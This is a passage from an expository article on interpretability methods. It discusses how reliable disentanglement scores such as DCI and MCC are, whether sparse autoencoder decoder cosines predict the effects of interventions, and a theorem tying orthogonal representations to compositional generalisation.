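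The established scores also have problems. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested several of them, though not IWO, in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, using artificial representations with an exactly known relationship to the true factors. When there were as many coordinates as factors, DCI disentanglement was close to zero for almost any mixing. But when mixed representations had more coordinates than factors, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many to about 0.80 with ten times as many. SAEs usually have far more latents than a benchmark has labelled factors, so a high DCI score for an SAE could be very misleading.

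Another common score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each factor with one coordinate and averages the correlations. It approached 1 for mixed representations when the factors were highly correlated. It also reached 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many coordinates as samples. Joshi and colleagues recommend also reporting the score of a random representation for comparison. If an orthogonality metric disagrees with DCI or MCC, either the orthogonality metric or the disentanglement score may be wrong.

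### When a direction matches but has no effect

Some tests compare an SAE's decoder columns with the true directions instead of with one another. Bal examined whether a close match predicts the effect of an intervention. For each true feature, Bal found the nearest decoder column, set the corresponding latent to zero, and measured how much the feature's output dropped relative to the average change in the other outputs. A high ratio means removing the latent mainly affects the intended feature.

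Across a well-trained and a poorly trained SAE, the correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of this ratio was 0.657. In a later run that counted only latents that fired, the correlation was 0.859 for the well-trained SAE and 0.471 for the poorly trained one, so cosines were less informative for the SAE that needed checking more.

The earlier count of 17 latents that never fired needs a correction. The body of Bal's paper counts them among the best matches for all 22 features, however weak, and names only one as above the 0.90 cosine threshold, although the abstract describes all 17 as passing it. In the later run, 18 features passed in the poorly trained SAE, and three of their latents never fired. The two latents that never fired in the well-trained SAE had cosines above 0.999.

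All the silent latents in the later run belonged to the opposite pairs described earlier, where one latent matches two features but fires for only one. Forcing such a latent to activate with the opposite sign still produced the missing feature, and affected it at least 143 times as much as the other features. These columns could therefore be used to steer the network but not to detect the missing feature.

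In this example, scoring dictionaries by absolute cosines can also favor the wrong dictionary. A correct dictionary needs two opposite columns for each pair of features, so its coherence is 1, the maximum. A dictionary that merges each pair into one column can have a lower overlap score even though it cannot detect half of these features.

Bal's main results come from a small artificial network with one training run per SAE, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. In a first check on GPT-2, the true concept directions were unknown, so Bal estimated them from example sentences. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a decoder column with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the estimated direction, and one of the seven matching latents never fired when its concept was present.

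### The case for using orthogonality

The strongest theoretical argument that orthogonality indicates disentanglement concerns generalisation to new combinations of familiar concepts. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what properties a representation must have for a simple classifier trained on some combinations to work on all the others. They also require the classifier to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it is trained on.

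When feature directions overlap, a classifier can mistake one feature for another. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and we train a linear classifier to detect the first, using inputs with neither feature, only the first, or both. These inputs have activation vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1.6, 0.8), so the boundary with the widest margin is where the first coordinate equals 0.5. An input with only the second feature has the vector (0.6, 0.8), so the classifier wrongly detects the first feature.

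If the missing combination is instead the one with both features, the widest-margin classifier classifies it correctly, so the result depends on which combinations were in the training data. With directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the boundary is the same whichever combination is missing, and the classifier is always correct.

Uselis and colleagues prove that, for two-valued concepts and linear classifiers trained in a standard way, stable generalisation requires each activation vector to be a sum of one part per concept. The change in the vector between a concept's two values must also be orthogonal to the corresponding changes for other concepts. Together, these two conditions are sufficient under the same assumptions.

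They then measured existing image models, including CLIP and DINO. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, lower than either. Models whose activations were closer to a sum of separate parts also generalised better to new combinations, but this comparison measured additivity, not orthogonality.

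The theorem has limited relevance to overcomplete dictionaries. It covers concepts that can occur in every combination, and Uselis and colleagues show that classifying all the combinations requires at least as many dimensions as concepts. An SAE has many more latents than dimensions, and only a few latents are active at a time. The theorem also concerns the directions of known concepts, and low cosines between decoder columns do not establish that the columns match any concepts.

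The practical case is stronger. Computing decoder cosines requires only the weights, whereas DCI, MIG and IWO all need labelled factors. Researchers comparing hundreds of SAEs can use cosines to quickly find those with many near-duplicates or a strong shared direction. Overlap also limits how precisely researchers can change one feature, as the intervention theorem in the previous section showed. This matters to anyone planning to edit features by adding decoder columns, even when the overlap accurately reflects the data.

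A bad orthogonality score is a reason to inspect a dictionary before rejecting it, because related concepts, opposite features and circular features such as the months can all produce high cosines. Good scores are much less informative. Even random columns have low overlap, and PCA's exact orthogonality gave it no advantage in the known-object test of archetypal SAEs.
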